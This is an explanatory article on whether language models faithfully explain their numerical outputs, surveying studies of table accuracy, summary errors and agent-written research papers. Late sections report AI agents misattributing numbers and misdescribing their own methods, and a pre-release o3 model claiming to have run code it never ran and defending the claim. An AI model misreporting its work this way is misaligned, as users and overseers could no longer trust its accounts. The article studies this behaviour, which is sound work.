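# Can large language models be trusted to summarise and explain their own numerical outputs?

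## What does it mean for a model to explain a number it produced?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People often ask these assistants for numerical output, such as the answer to a sum, a table of survey results, a risk score for a patient, or a regression that the model codes and runs itself. They then tend to ask the same model what the figures show or how it got them. The reply usually reads well, but it may misstate the figures or describe a calculation that never took place. To judge the reply, a reader has to know what kind of process produced the number and exactly what the question asked for.

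### Where the numbers come from

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the network takes "So long and thanks for" as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token, including 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". The system draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next becomes 0.77. LLMs produce digits in the same way. Because the draw is random, asking the same question twice can produce different numbers. Operators can make the draw less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* compares to a creativity dial.

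A model can produce a numerical output, meaning any number, score or table, in four ways. The simplest is to write the number directly. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The square root of 4 is", which a model has to complete with 2, as an example of what next-word prediction can teach. The model shows no working, and whatever computation led to the 2 took place inside the network, in the intermediate values (activations) it calculates to predict the next token.

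A model can also work the number out in text before it answers. Researchers call this written reasoning "chain of thought". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical response squares the legs, adds the squares to get 169, takes the root to get 13, and sums the three sides to get 30 cm. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so an intermediate result can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. The paper also describes a model that gives the hypotenuse as 16, which would make the perimeter 33 cm, but later states that it is adding "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter.

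A model can also produce a number as a prediction or a score. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave models short profiles built from rows of data and asked for a prediction about each. One profile described a married woman under 30 in an entry-level research job who earns less than $3,000 a month and works no overtime, and the models were asked whether she was likely to leave her job soon. They answered yes or no, but a request for a probability or a mark out of ten works the same way. Because the user supplies no formula, a user who asks "How did you get that?" is asking which features of the profile moved the answer, and in which direction.

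Finally, the model can write a program, have separate software run it, and report the result. The code, logs and result files exist outside the model, so anyone with access can inspect them or rerun the computation. *Moxia* (2026) describes a system for mathematical questions that leaves very little to the language model. On one query, the model supplies only the values n=7 and k=3. An ordinary program does all the mathematics and records its steps, and the explanation on the user's screen is generated from that record. Of the 4,780 questions that the system answered correctly in its test, 4,770 came with a derivation; for the rest, the screen states that no explanation is available. General-purpose assistants tie the explanation less closely to the computation. They run the code, then write about it token by token, like the rest of their text.

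A reader who sees only "60.0%" cannot tell which of these processes produced it, and one answer often mixes several. For example, code may compute the percentages for each group while the model writes the overall figure directly.

### What the user may be asking for

Suppose a company surveys its customers in two regions, and a model tabulates the results.

| Region | Respondents | Satisfied | Share satisfied |
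|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 78 | 65.0% |
| South | 80 | 44 | 55.0% |

The model reports that 60.0% of customers overall are satisfied. When the user asks how it got that figure, it replies that it divided the total number of satisfied respondents by the total number of respondents.

That is the right method, and it gives a different number. The satisfied respondents come to 78 + 44 = 122, the respondents to 120 + 80 = 200, and 122/200 is 61.0%. What does give 60.0% is the plain average of the two percentages, (65.0 + 55.0)/2. The plain average counts the regions equally although North has half as many respondents again as South; with the proper weights the sum is 0.6 × 65.0 + 0.4 × 55.0 = 61.0. So the model has described a correct method which, properly carried out on this table, cannot have produced the number it reported. The plain average is the obvious suspect, though the figure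 alone doesn't convict it, because an addition slip that turned 122 into 120 would lead to 60.0% as well. (Changing the table and asking again can separate the two.)

A user who asks a model to "explain this result" could want any of three things. One is a summary, which restates the figures in words. If the table shows North ten points ahead of South, a good summary says so, and a bad one says that the regions are about equally satisfied. A summary is judged only against the table, so it can be accurate even if the number in it is wrong. If the model's table wrongly gives overall satisfaction as 60.0%, "overall satisfaction is 60.0%" is still an accurate summary.

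A method explanation is an account of how the model obtained the number, and it is correct if it describes the process that actually took place. If the model averaged the two percentages, "I averaged the two percentages" would be a correct method explanation of an incorrect result. The reply about dividing all by all describes a sound method but misreports how the model did the calculation.

The user may also want a substantive explanation, one about the world, of why customers in the North are happier. If the model answers that northern branches have shorter queues, someone would have to measure the queues to check this, because neither the table nor a perfect record of the arithmetic contains any data on them.

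"Why is it 60%?" can be a question about division or about customers, and a model may answer either in the same confident tone. A reader who checks the answer against the wrong standard will accept claims that should be rejected. For example, someone might recompute every percentage, find them all correct, and then accept the remark about queues without checking whether queues were the cause.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

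A self-explanation is any explanation a model gives of its own output. Researchers judge self-explanations on two properties that are easy to confuse, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction in the form that later work has mostly kept. They point to systems in which an extra component learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. This training teaches the component to write convincing explanations, but doesn't tie them to what the rest of the system did.

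If the model in fact averaged the two percentages, the survey reply is plausible but not faithful. Conversely, a complete log of the activations behind the 60.0% would be faithful but would convince nobody, because nobody could read it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that faithful explanations can be too technical or opaque to act on. It also notes that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation. Such an explanation is useful because a user who reads "I averaged the two percentages" can spot the mistake and correct it.

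Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The danger in the survey is smaller but of the same type. A careful user asks about the method to catch errors like the plain average. The model gives the correct method in its reply, so the user is reassured and puts the incorrect 60.0% in the slides.

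Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it closely, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Explanations of numbers are slightly easier to check, because the reader can sometimes apply the stated method and compare the results. In the survey example, this exposes the false account in a minute. But a matching result is only weak evidence that the model used the method it stated. If each region had had 100 respondents and the percentages had stayed the same, both methods would have given 60.0%, and the check would have missed the false account.

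Barez and colleagues give the fullest recent account of what "accurately reflects" should require. On their definition, a faithful explanation gives a correct causal abstraction of the computation, a simplified picture that may leave out most of the detail provided it gets the important causes right. Each step must matter, so the explanation shouldn't include a step that could be replaced by its negation without changing the answer. The answer must also depend on the steps. They suggest that if the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" is added to the triangle question, a model may copy 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint. The explanation must also disclose every critical cause. They add soundness, meaning that the reasoning should follow proper standards such as those of logic, but they concede that this isn't a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly.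 The concession matters for numbers because an explanation that accurately reports that a model averaged 65.0 and 55.0 is still faithful, even though the averaging is bad statistics.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected that researchers would always find some input on which an explanation method fails, because any explanation simplifies. They therefore asked for degrees of faithfulness, which might differ across tasks and kinds of input. For a user with a table, a faithful enough explanation should name the quantities and operations that produced the figure, but it can leave out the rest.

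### Sarkar's case that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, takes a much harder line, based on how the models work. To explain an output, the system runs the model again, predicting one token after another as it did for the output itself. This procedure does not include any inspection of the earlier run. A real explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or activations involved in the output. If the model has no access to these while it writes the explanation, Sarkar argues, it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect them. In his view, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt does not help. The request may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism. He proposes calling such statements "exoplanations",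 because they stand outside the thing they appear to explain.

Lawyers in New York filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which told them the cases were real. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) explain that agreement between a model's statements shows only self-consistency. A faithful explanation requires self-consistency, but even when an answer and its explanation agree, they may still come from different processes inside the model.

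Sarkar accepts some explanations from AI products, including citations that the user can follow and descriptions of the output that a separate, deterministic mechanism generates. He also observes that someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and has little use for an account of how the network came up with it. When a number comes from code such as a formula, a reader can check any description of the code against the code itself. When the model writes a figure such as 60.0% directly, there is no code to check, so his argument applies in full.

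However, Sarkar's claim that this is impossible is conditional. When a user asks for an explanation in the same conversation, the earlier text is part of the model's input, and Hugging Face notes that systems commonly store intermediate calculations and reuse them to save time. The model may therefore still have access to some of the calculations behind the 60.0%, though this doesn't show that it uses them in its explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat Sarkar's argument but conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely.

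Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether fairly small models have access to what influenced their answers when they explain them. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models this raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet in three of the four models tested, the explanations credited the expert in 1.8 percent of cases or fewer. The transcripts alone can't show whether the explanations made no use of the expert's claim or used it without naming it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the networks for signs that they used it. In the three main models, no promising measurement survived its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but a complication in the size of the interventions weakens that result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that access is "not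 established", which does not mean that it cannot exist. On the other side, Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will answer next.

Another reply is that Sarkar asks for the wrong kind of explanation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the complaint that LLMs cannot explain themselves equates explaining with tracing a mechanism, whereas "why did you say that?" usually asks for a justification, which people give without any view of their own neurons. Sarkar himself grants that explanations between people rarely go down to that level. The reply has some merit for opinions and advice, but it works less well for figures. Someone who asks where 60.0% came from wants to know which quantities went into which operation. That is a question about what happened, even though answering it doesn't require a list of activations.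 Dividing 122 by 200 would justify 61.0%, but the model never reported that number.

Product design can prevent a model from giving even this modest account. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes conversations in which the system keeps the visible input and output from each step but discards the reasoning tokens, the working that the model generates before it answers. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* adds that users of models such as o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of that working. If a user asks "how did you get 60.0%?" one turn later, the model's input may no longer contain the calculation.

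## How accurate are the tables models write and the summaries they give of them?

Readers can often look up the correct value of a figure that a model gives, even though they can seldom see how the model produced it. Researchers have tested models this way in two situations. In the first, the model has to write a table without being given the data, so the numbers come from its training or from web pages that a search tool finds. In the second, the model has the correct figures and only needs to put them into words.

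### Tables written without a data source

In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and other general-purpose tools could reproduce some of the growth rates that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes in its *World Economic Outlook*. According to the prompt quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, they asked for a table of 56 figures from the latest issue, covering growth in the G7 countries for each year from 2018 to 2025. The IMF team entered the prompt ten times in a single conversation, once in each of ten separate conversations, and five times in a conversation with a copy of the report loaded.

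ChatGPT was correct 34 percent of the time in the single conversation, 17 percent in the separate conversations and 14 percent with the report loaded. These are probably percentages of individual figures, because counting only fully correct tables across ten entries could have given 30 or 40 percent but not 34. If so, an average table from a separate conversation had nine or ten correct figures out of 56.

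The gap between 34 and 17 percent may arise because the model can copy from earlier tables in the same conversation, which are part of its input. The ten entries are therefore not independent attempts, and a fairly good first table would improve the whole series. For somebody who opens a new chat and asks once, 17 percent is the more relevant figure.

The 14 percent is more surprising, since the model had the source. It is based on only five entries, but it shows that loading a document doesn't guarantee correct figures. A long report contains many tables, and the model still has to find the right one and read the right row.

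Tebrake and colleagues call the wrong figures "dangerously 'reasonable'". *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) had already given an example in which a generative AI tool, asked for a debt figure, returned 117.1. The published figures were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The answer lies between them, so a reader with a rough idea of the country's debt would have no reason to doubt it. Tebrake and colleagues' own tool, StatGPT, uses a language model only to write queries to official databases.

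Two members of the Market Research Society's Census and GeoDemographics Group, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, ran a smaller trial on British data. For the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), they asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose a year from before the web because they assumed that only a few statistical sites would hold the answer. They took the correct values from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). These are some of the answers they got on 4 and 5 June 2025:

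| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Google search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
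| Llama 3.1 without web access, second run | −1.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | −0.9% |

Only Gemini was right at the first attempt. Claude found the right ONS page but looked at annual data and gave no figures. When the testers tried again on another day, ChatGPT declined to answer but explained how to do the calculation. Llama 3.1, which could draw only on its training, gave four different sets of numbers in four runs.

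ChatGPT's two errors of 0.1 points came from an old ONS page, still online, with data that stopped in 2018. ChatGPT copied the page correctly, but ONS has since revised the figures for the first two quarters of 1973. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* reports Nellis's view that the errors came primarily from search algorithms choosing outdated pages. This explains ChatGPT's errors well, but a revision of 0.1 points can't explain why Perplexity showed the economy growing in all four quarters.

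One of the two values in Google's summary for the fourth quarter may be the correct change on a year earlier, although the question was about the change on the previous quarter. Compounding the four ONS figures (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996) gives growth of 3.7% over the year to the fourth quarter, which matches that value.

The trial covered one question and a handful of runs, too few to estimate an error rate. The products were also changing quickly. When Nellis and Furness returned to them in September 2025, Google's chatbot and its search summary had begun to agree. The more durable finding is that the wrong answers were all believable, and that a second run often gave a different one.

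### Four ways a summary can go wrong

Giving the model the data removes the problem of finding it. The model can still copy every digit correctly and write a false sentence. In the customer survey, 78 of 120 respondents in the North were satisfied (65.0%), against 44 of 80 in the South (55.0%). A summary of that table could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What the table supports |
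|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "In the South, 56% of customers are satisfied." | 55.0% |
| Wrong unit or base | "Satisfaction is 10% lower in the South." | 10 percentage points lower, or 15.4% lower |
| Wrong comparison | "With 78 satisfied customers against 44, the North is far ahead." | 65.0% against 55.0%, since the North had more respondents |
| Unsupported inference | "Satisfaction is significantly lower in the South." | A gap that chance could easily produce |

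A wrong value is the simplest to catch, because the reader only has to compare the sentence with the cell.

Errors of unit or base are harder to notice because the number looks familiar. The gap between the North's 65.0% and the South's 55.0% is 10 percentage points. Satisfaction is therefore 15.4% lower in the South than in the North (10/65), or 18.2% higher in the North than in the South (10/55). A reader who takes "10% lower" literally would put the South at 58.5%. The same type of error occurs when a word could refer to several statistics. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* gives the example of a system that equates "inflation" with whichever indicator is easiest to find, although consumer prices and the GDP deflator (which covers everything an economy produces) can rise at different rates.

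Both counts in the wrong comparison are correct, but comparing them doesn't show where customers are happier, because the regions had different numbers of respondents.

Checking the word "significantly" requires a calculation that the table doesn't contain. In statistics, the word means that a difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and the standard method here is a two-proportion test. If the two regions were really the same, the best estimate of their common share would be the overall 61.0%. Samples of 120 and 80 would then typically differ by √(0.61 × 0.39 × (1/120 + 1/80)), which is about 0.070, or 7.0 percentage points. The survey's gap of 10.0 points is about 1.42 times that (z ≈ 1.42). If the regions did not differ, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear in about 16 percent of surveys (p ≈ 0.16). That is above the usual 5 percent cut-off, so the difference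 is not significant.

The percentages alone can't show whether the difference is significant. With twice as many respondents in each region and the same shares, z would be about 2.01, p would fall just below 0.05, and the same sentence would be acceptable. A model that writes "significantly" just because the gap is ten points may be right about one table and wrong about another with identical percentages. The remark about queues is also an unsupported inference, which no statistical test on this table could justify.

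### Summaries of figures the model was given

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 allows defendants to challenge convictions and sentences with statistical evidence of racial disparities. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, evaluated a tool that drafts such evidence from 95,000 prison records. Ordinary programs calculate the statistics because Komarla considered language models too unreliable to do so. GPT-5-mini then receives the estimates, confidence intervals, p-values, table cells and sample sizes, and writes them up. The model starts with correct figures, so any failure is in the summary. Komarla founded the company behind the tool, which is a possible conflict of interest, though the published scores are not especially flattering.

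GPT-5-mini wrote 30 reports, each on a different combination of county, sentence, ethnic group and prior record. People with at least upper-division undergraduate training in statistics scored the reports from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, and so did the model.

| What the reports had to do | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute disparities to systemic factors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explain the limits of the dataset | 0.94 | 0.75 |
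| Explain the p-value | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Explain the confidence interval of the odds ratio | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Reconcile the statistical methods | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Explain what sample size means for the odds ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Reports earn credit under the rubric for putting figures in context, and a report could do this well and still misquote a number. The overall figure of 76 percent is therefore not the share of sentences that were correct.

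The reports were weakest on sample size. They often gave the number of people in each group without explaining that small groups make estimates less reliable. For example, one comparison of sentences for drug crimes found an odds ratio of 0.48 for Black people relative to White people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.38. The data are therefore compatible with odds anywhere from about a tenth as high to more than twice as high. A summary that reported only "about half the odds" would copy the estimate correctly but lead the court to an inference that the data cannot support.

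The reports also had trouble reconciling statistical methods. In the survey table, the relative risk divides one region's satisfied share by the other's, so northern customers are 65.0/55.0 = 1.18 times as likely to be satisfied. The odds ratio divides the odds, satisfied to unsatisfied, in each region, which gives (78/42)/(44/36) = 1.52. Both figures are correct, but a summary that turns 1.52 into "52% more likely" treats the odds ratio as a relative risk and nearly triples the difference, from 18% to 52%. The two measures are close when an outcome is rare, below roughly 10 percent, and differ more as it becomes more common. Komarla argues that a report has to explain this or it may mislead a court.

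The prompt told the model to attribute disparities to systemic factors, so the perfect score for attribution mostly measures whether it followed that instruction. The instruction was reasonable, because a table of criminal sentences is no evidence that any group is more inclined to crime, and a report that hinted at this could do real harm. But the table doesn't establish systemic causes either, and Komarla lists omitted variables among the limitations of the analysis. A statement that presents systemic causes as fact therefore goes beyond the data, but it still gets full marks under this rubric.

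A single report also doesn't show how much the next one might differ. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) gave OpenAI models 41 data science questions from university courses and ran each question 100 times. On the harder tasks, GPT-4o's scores varied widely between runs. For medium-level questions on charts and hard questions on supervised learning (fitting models that predict an outcome from data), the spread was at or near the maximum possible, so a single run was about as likely to produce a failed answer as a good one.

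For one question, the model had to test whether the mean of some aeroplane data equals 10. It always picked an appropriate test. It got the test statistic, p-value or critical region right in 72 of 100 runs and interpreted the result correctly in 82. In at least ten runs, then, a correct interpretation accompanied a wrong result, and a reader who checked only the interpretation would have missed the error. On a question about professors' teaching evaluations, the model reported results accurately in 92 percent of runs and interpreted the coefficients correctly in 99 percent, but 51 percent of its answers left out the p-value. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the relationship could be due to chance.

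These runs used GPT-4o and three smaller models that OpenAI has since replaced, and they date from March to June 2025. Ni and colleagues do not claim that newer models are as unstable. The models also wrote code for many of the answers, which raises the separate question of whether the report matches what the code did.

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a third study, did try to score accuracy directly. The study had three language models write 660 short explanations of electricity forecasts made by conventional forecasting models. In many cases the language model also received attribution values, which estimate how much each input pushed the forecast up or down. SHAP and LIME are two common methods for calculating these values. Two language models then rated each explanation from 1 to 5. To rate accuracy, they had to check whether the explanation gave the attribution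 values the correct sign and roughly the correct size.

Judges gave the explanations an average accuracy score of 4.53 out of 5 when they were written with SHAP values and 4.57 with LIME values. Explanations written without any attribution values scored 4.49, even though they had no such values to be faithful to. It is unclear what the judges were rewarding, but it may well have been an accurate tone. I would not treat these scores as evidence that the figures in the explanations are right.

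None of these three studies measured how often models miscopied numbers from the table into their sentences.

### Do written explanations help the reader decide?

Tebrake fears that people will use generative AI for official statistics because it is easy, and will ignore the disclaimer because the results look plausible. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) examined a similar concern in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They tested whether the explanations, which they call narratives, from the best-performing set-up in their earlier study improve decisions.

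A conventional forecasting model predicted the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris for 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for every forecast. The same two models then acted as judges, in place of human non-expert readers. They worked on five tasks, with and without the narratives, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
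|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in an experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts made from distorted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows are small enough to be chance. Narratives could still be useful, since three of the four differences are slightly positive and the margins of error are wide. But the judges already had the attribution values, which a narrative mostly repeats in prose, so it had little to add. The self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested did help observers, but in that study the model was explaining its own decisions.

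The placebo, a narrative written for a different week, should have been useless. Accuracy with it was 45.8%, about the same as with the real narrative. Mean confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. The evidence is a little weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the increases are about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and the placebo's effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

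The last row is more worrying. The researchers altered the household's past consumption so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks looked high, then ran the forecasting model on the false data. The narratives described the resulting forecasts as if they made sense. The judges recognised 30 percent of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15 percent with one. On the unaltered weeks, they correctly accepted 95.0 percent of forecasts without a narrative and 98.3 percent with one. The narratives seem to have made the judges more willing to accept forecasts, whether or not they were sound.

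It is not yet known whether people would respond in the same way. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing, but they say only studies with human readers can settle this. They cite earlier experiments in which people who were given explanations accepted more of an AI system's wrong recommendations, and the human-AI teams performed no better. Those explanations were mostly charts and highlighted inputs, though, rather than prose. Komarla plans to study how attorneys use the sentencing reports, including whether the format creates new risks of misinterpretation.

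## When a model runs code, does its report match what ran?

Komarla's sentencing tool used ordinary programs to compute the statistics and a language model only to write about them. When a user gives a dataset to a general-purpose assistant, the model also writes the program. Running code removes arithmetic as a source of error, since a program that divides 122 by 200 gets 0.61 every time. But the model still chooses which result to quote and how to describe it.

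A script for the customer survey might save four correct results: 0.650 for the North, 0.550 for the South, 0.600 for the average of the two regions and 0.610 for all respondents together. If the model then writes that 60.0% of customers overall are satisfied, it has attached a correct number to the wrong quantity, an error called misattribution. A fabricated number, on the other hand, doesn't come from any computation or event. A reader who suspects fabrication will probably search the saved results for the figure, and in this case would find 0.600 there.

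A research project can save thousands of values in its files, many from failed attempts, comparison models and repeats of the same experiment. Readers of the finished paper usually see none of those files.

### Papers by nine research agents

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced the numbers in papers written by AI agents back to the agents' files. These agents are language models that can run programs, read files and work through many steps without help. The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Kim and colleagues released in 2026. For each task, an agent received a computer to work on and a recent paper from a field such as quantum computing, plasma physics or materials science. It had to choose a direction for follow-up research, run the experiments and submit a new paper with its full working directory. Nine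 agents attempted fifteen tasks each, which gave 135 papers.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, graded every paper four times against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The first check was for research integrity, and a paper had to meet every criterion in it, such as that its numbers trace back to recorded outputs and that the code does what the paper describes. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed, and none of those also passed the later checks on completeness and scientific merit.

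The figure of 21 makes the papers look worse than they are, because a paper failed the integrity test if it failed any one criterion. The judge checked each paper against about 18 criteria on average. Across all the papers, it marked 469 of 2,376 criteria, or about a fifth, as failed.

Failures were most common on criteria that compared the write-up with the work. Criteria on whether the paper agreed with the code failed 52 percent of the time, and those on whether numbers could be traced failed 38 percent. One paper reported 400 epochs (passes through the training data) where the logs recorded 320. Another reported results from ten random seeds (starting values for repeated runs) when the agent had run nine. A third described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. Criteria on open cheating, such as typing the desired result into the code, failed 1 percent of the time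 or less.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked by hand for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, because a failed criterion doesn't show whether a wrong number was invented or misplaced. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to a result for the quantity the paper described. The other 53 had no such support. For 47 of these, the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The annotators found no source for the other six.

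So 89 percent of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. The sample contained a higher proportion of easily traced numbers than the papers as a whole, and after the researchers weighted it to correct for this, the share was 81 percent. In the second of their two samples, roughly seven in ten numbers were traceable after the same correction.

The misattributed numbers fell into recurring patterns:

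| Pattern | What the paper reported | Where the value occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline that the method was meant to improve on |
| Wrong aggregation | An average error over three seeds | The result for one seed, or an absolute error in place of a relative one |
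| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control using raw inputs | An error of 0.1437 for a version using a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for extra quantum gates | A timer that recorded 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in a configuration file |

Some of these errors would change what a reader concludes. If a paper credits the new method with the baseline's score, the comparison is invalid. Researchers run several seeds to see how much a result varies from run to run, and reporting a single seed as an average hides that variation.

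The timer, however, may match 1.57 only by coincidence. An agent looking for a gate multiplier would have no apparent reason to copy the duration of a program step, so it may have taken the number from somewhere else or made it up. Such coincidences are common in large result files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of reported numbers so that the new values were certainly wrong, 88 percent of the altered values still matched something in the files. A number that an agent made up would therefore usually have a match too, and could end up among the 47.

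A match is stronger evidence of misattribution when the matching entry is closely related to the claimed result, such as the baseline's fidelity or one of the three seeds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that few matches were unrelated. Still, the 81 percent is the share of unsupported numbers with a possible source in the files, and it doesn't prove that the agents took them from there. A missing match doesn't prove that a number was invented, either, because some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have worked out others while writing, without saving the calculation.

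The hand count was also limited to numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, because whole numbers are mostly counts and years. It therefore excluded any false claim of ten seeds or 400 epochs. The 81 percent figure describes results, and the agents' accounts of their methods may be wrong in other ways.

### Large differences between agents

The nine agents made these errors at different rates. The last column of this table gives the share of numbers that an automatic checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace to a specific result. The checker misses about two-thirds of the traceable numbers, so these shares are minimums.

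| Agent | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Integrity criteria passed | Numbers tied to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 17.3% |
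| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 16.7% |

The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured the two OpenAI agents, which came out on top. Favouritism is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the checker, which uses no language model, also put them far ahead, and Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest failures in their work when it regraded 30 of the papers. But Claude passed 12 of those 30, while the original judge had passed six, so a pass rate from a single AI judge depends a good deal on which model is the judge.

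In the table, Claude Opus 5.5 gets high marks from the judge, but the checker could trace few of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that the judge looked at only a few headline figures in each paper. This agent may have reported those correctly, while the rest of its numbers were as hard to trace as those of weaker agents. If they are right, a reader who checks a paper's headline figures learns little about its other figures.

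Longer runs had lower integrity scores because the less reliable agents tended to run for longer. Among runs by the same agent on comparable tasks, longer runs did not score lower, so the overall pattern isn't evidence that agents lose track of their own files as the work goes on.

These findings come from one benchmark of fifteen tasks in the computational and physical sciences. The checker could process only 99 of the 135 papers, including four by GPT-6 Astra. Two members of the research team labelled the numbers, but only 48 numbers were labelled by both. They agreed on 94 percent of those, after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all to "wrong source". The study may therefore have slightly undercounted wrong-source errors.

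### Computations that never happened

Better evidence of fabrication comes from *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, published in April 2025. They tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. This version had no tool for running code, yet it claimed to have run code and defended the claim when challenged. Misattribution can't explain this, because the model had no real results to mix up.

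A user of the finished product would have found the same claim, "I ran this in Python", harder to dismiss. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes models that can use Python to analyse data while they reason. The claim could therefore be true in one conversation and false in the next, and only a record of what ran can show which it is.

Transluce suggested that part of the cause is that the model can lose access to its earlier reasoning. If the system has discarded that reasoning, as in the conversations that OpenAI's developer guide describes, a model asked about a figure has the figure in its input but not the working. It still has to produce a reply, and a short Python script is a believable origin for a number. Once the model has claimed to have run the script, that claim becomes part of its input, which may be why the next reply defends it.

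This hypothesis could explain false answers to follow-up questions, but not a false claim in the same reply as the figure, because the model's reasoning for that reply is still available.

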